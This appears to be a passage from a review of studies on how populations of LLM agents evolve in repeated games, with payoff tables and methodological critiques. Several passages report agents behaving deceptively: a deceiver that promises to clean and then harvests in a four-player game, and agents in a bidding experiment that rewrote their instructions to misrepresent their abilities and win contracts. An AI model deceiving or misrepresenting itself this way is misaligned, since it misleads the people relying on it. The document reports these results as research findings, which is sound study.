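In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked language models to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in words, and then turned these into code. They did this because models can misread a long list of past moves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the design with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and then with four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (2026).

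In both studies, each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each style of prompt, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds. A simulated population of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process, in which agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and each new agent replaces a random one. An agent inherits only an attitude, and plays a random strategy with that attitude in each match. The process stops when all agents have the same attitude. Different models never play each other, so the process compares attitudes only within one model.

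The table gives the percentage of 500 runs with the most direct prompt in which the aggressive attitude took over. The population started with either four agents of each attitude, or eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude.

| Model | 4 aggressive, no mistakes | 4 aggressive, 10% mistakes | 8 aggressive, no mistakes | 8 aggressive, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
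| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| If payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

The last row shows the aggressive agents' starting share, so the high figures in the last column mostly reflect the starting mix. But mistakes do help aggression, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max they helped enough for selection to favour it.

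Some of the takeovers are also due to the tiny population. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies earn more than its aggressive ones against both types of opponent. They earn 1.89 per round versus 1.00 against aggressive strategies, and 2.98 versus 1.89 against cooperative ones. Cooperators therefore earn more in any mixture of the two, so under the replicator equation the aggressors would always die out.

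In a population of 12, aggressors can still take over by chance. If neutral agents count as cooperators, which they closely resemble, these payoffs give eight aggressors a 13% chance of taking over, close to the 12% in the simulation. With 80 aggressors among 120 agents, the chance would be less than one in a billion.

Cooperative and neutral strategies were much harder to separate. Without mistakes, they usually cooperate with each other in every round and earn the same, like TFT and ALLC, so which one takes over is mostly a matter of chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each took over in 49% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt for the Western models, and in six of twelve for the Chinese models. But when a different model turned a random tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the cooperative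 attitude won most often in nine of their twelve combinations instead of six. The rate of aggressive takeovers with the direct prompt changed by at most four percentage points. The evidence that aggression does badly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the cooperative attitude beats the neutral one.

Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the company behind a model is the best predictor of the outcome, but the prompt seems to matter at least as much. A second style of prompt described the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and a third asked the model to criticise and improve its first strategy. With eight aggressive agents at the start and no mistakes, aggressive takeovers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12% with the direct prompt to 32% with the second style and 59% with the third. Among the four Western models, changing the prompt for a given model moved this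 figure by 24 to 47 percentage points, compared with 24 to 34 points for changing the model under a given prompt.

Every run of the simulation draws on the same 75 strategies for a given model and prompt. The model might write different ones if asked again, so running the simulation more often would not settle such comparisons.

### Larger groups

Reciprocity is harder in a group, because an agent cannot punish one defector without also hurting everyone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games. In one of these, the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so a player gets back 0.5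 units from their own contribution in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. Users compared payoffs with random others and tended to copy those doing better. In the larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, with low total payoffs. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies did badly in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches, so success in two-player matches is a poor guide to which strategies spread in larger groups.

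This is one of the more realistic designs, because users can copy one another's choice of model and instructions. But it assumes that they choose by payoff alone and don't write new instructions.

### Agents that read each other's code or send messages

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read the opponent's program before choosing a move. Each agent had one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where that helped. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results, then rewrote its own program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing and ran replicator dynamics on the average payoffs.

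In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. The pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

Unlike the strategies in the previous studies, these agents adapted to their opponents during the ten matches. The payoff table therefore compares three ways of adapting, much like the tables for learning rules. But the agents did not pass on anything they had learned to the next generation.

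Messages between agents can change which type wins. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used the small open model Gemma 3 12B and told each agent to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Each pairing played 15 games of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which one move in ten went wrong. When the agents could send messages, their average payoffs per round were as follows.

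| Payoff to the row type | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type, so under the replicator equation they take over any mixed population that includes them. Without messages, the neutral type was the most likely to be stable. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that messages help honest agents recover from mistakes, and that selection then removes the deceivers.

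In the table, selection towards benevolent agents makes everyone worse off, since an all-neutral population earns 2.33 per agent and an all-benevolent one earns only 1.90. Despite their label, the benevolent agents cooperated in only about a third of rounds overall, and they earned more than their neutral partners, by 2.34 to 1.84. Their advantage in a neutral population is 0.01, which is tiny for an average over so few games. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled the games 2,000 times, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resulting tables.

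Messages helped deceivers in a four-player game where agents either harvested apples or cleaned up waste for everyone's benefit. One deceiver playing with three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without. Each benevolent agent earned 1.38 with messages and 2.14 without. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others could not stop it from benefiting from their cleaning.

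In the reverse case, a lone benevolent agent earned 0.79 while three deceivers earned 3.32 each. Tirapongprasert and colleagues take this to mean that a benevolent agent cannot invade, but the comparison doesn't establish that. When mutants are rare in a large population, most deceivers are in groups that contain only deceivers, so the relevant comparison is between 0.79 and what deceivers earn in those groups. The fair-minded learners in the donation game spread even though they never earned more than their selfish partners.

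### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by ten speeds up replicator dynamics without changing which strategies are equilibria or where the population ends up. In a finite population, however, it can strengthen selection, as raising α does in α-Rank.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models play differently when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same factor. Five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in total, each against copies of itself. The prompt stated the payoffs as penalties. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and Han and colleagues multiplied them by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the prompt's language and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

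| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Han and colleagues compared these results with a simulated population of 100 agents that could play ALLD, ALLC, TFT or win-stay, lose-shift. As payoffs grew in the simulation, selection became stronger and ALLD took over almost completely. The language models, taken together, instead played less like ALLD as payoffs grew, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. The simulated share of ALLD rose in all eighty versions of the population model that Han and colleagues tried, so none of them removed the difference.

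Han and colleagues warn that the simulation describes selection among strategies, while the language models were fixed agents that did not undergo selection. They therefore interpret the gap between the two results as descriptive only, not as a failed prediction.

The more important result for tournaments is that a model's behaviour depends on the units at all. A payoff table measured with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may not hold for the same model when the payoffs are 500, 300, 100 and 0, although the two games are equivalent in theory. Averages across models can hide this effect, because some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew and others became less so.

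The labels researchers give their agents also don't reliably predict how the agents play. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 did so at larger scales as well. Han and colleagues could not identify the cause, though the wording of the game may have contributed. Researchers who run tournaments between "selfish" and "cooperative" agents therefore need to check how the agents actually play, as Zúñiga Bolívar did by measuring how often each kind of strategy cooperated.

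### Agents that change between generations

In the simplest experiments that let agents change from one generation to the next, agents switch between strategies on a fixed list. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) had language models play a group dilemma in which some strategies punish defectors, and agents imitated others with higher payoffs. The results largely agreed with a classical model of punishment. This was to be expected, because the models followed their assigned classical strategies without error when choosing whether to cooperate, and their own inclinations hardly mattered.

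In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a donor game in which they chose how much to give to others. The top half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o.

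Selection may not have caused these changes. If Claude tends to make strategies a little more generous when it rewrites them, cooperation would rise even if survivors were chosen at random. The replicator-mutator equation has separate terms for selection and mutation, but an experiment needs a control group to separate their effects.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, and a new agent replaced any that went bankrupt. The new agent received a rewritten copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. Claude rewrote the instructions without knowing what the market rewarded, and the agents never found out how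 they were doing.

One market paid 100 for any answer and deducted 500 if the answer was wrong. The other also paid 100 but charged 1 for each token, the unit of text a model produces. In the control, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents and chose parents at random. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
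|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection clearly made the two markets diverge. It also made accuracy collapse in the second market, where agents were neither rewarded nor penalised for it, because shorter answers leave less room for working out the problem. Judging by the control, rewriting alone may account for about half of the rise in accuracy in the first market, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of selection. However, the change in the control was not statistically significant.

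In each market the most profitable instructions spread, as a table of fixed agents would predict. But such a table would include only the original instructions, not the new ones that Claude wrote along the way. It also wouldn't require game theory, because an agent's earnings did not depend on how the others answered.

The way new agents arise can matter as much as selection. Pilgrim and colleagues asked only for variation. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves code for a team capture-the-flag game, instead has a language model try to improve each strategy or design a completely different one. Because these mutations are attempts to find a better strategy, they may find one that blind mutation would take very long to reach. Agents can also change without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote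 their own instructions and began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

None of these experiments directly tested the fixed-table method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A direct test would require measuring a payoff table for the starting agents, using it to predict which type spreads, and then retraining or rewriting the same agents to see whether the prediction holds. As a step in this direction, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest training their program-writing agents by reinforcement learning on the payoffs and adding the new agents to the pool.
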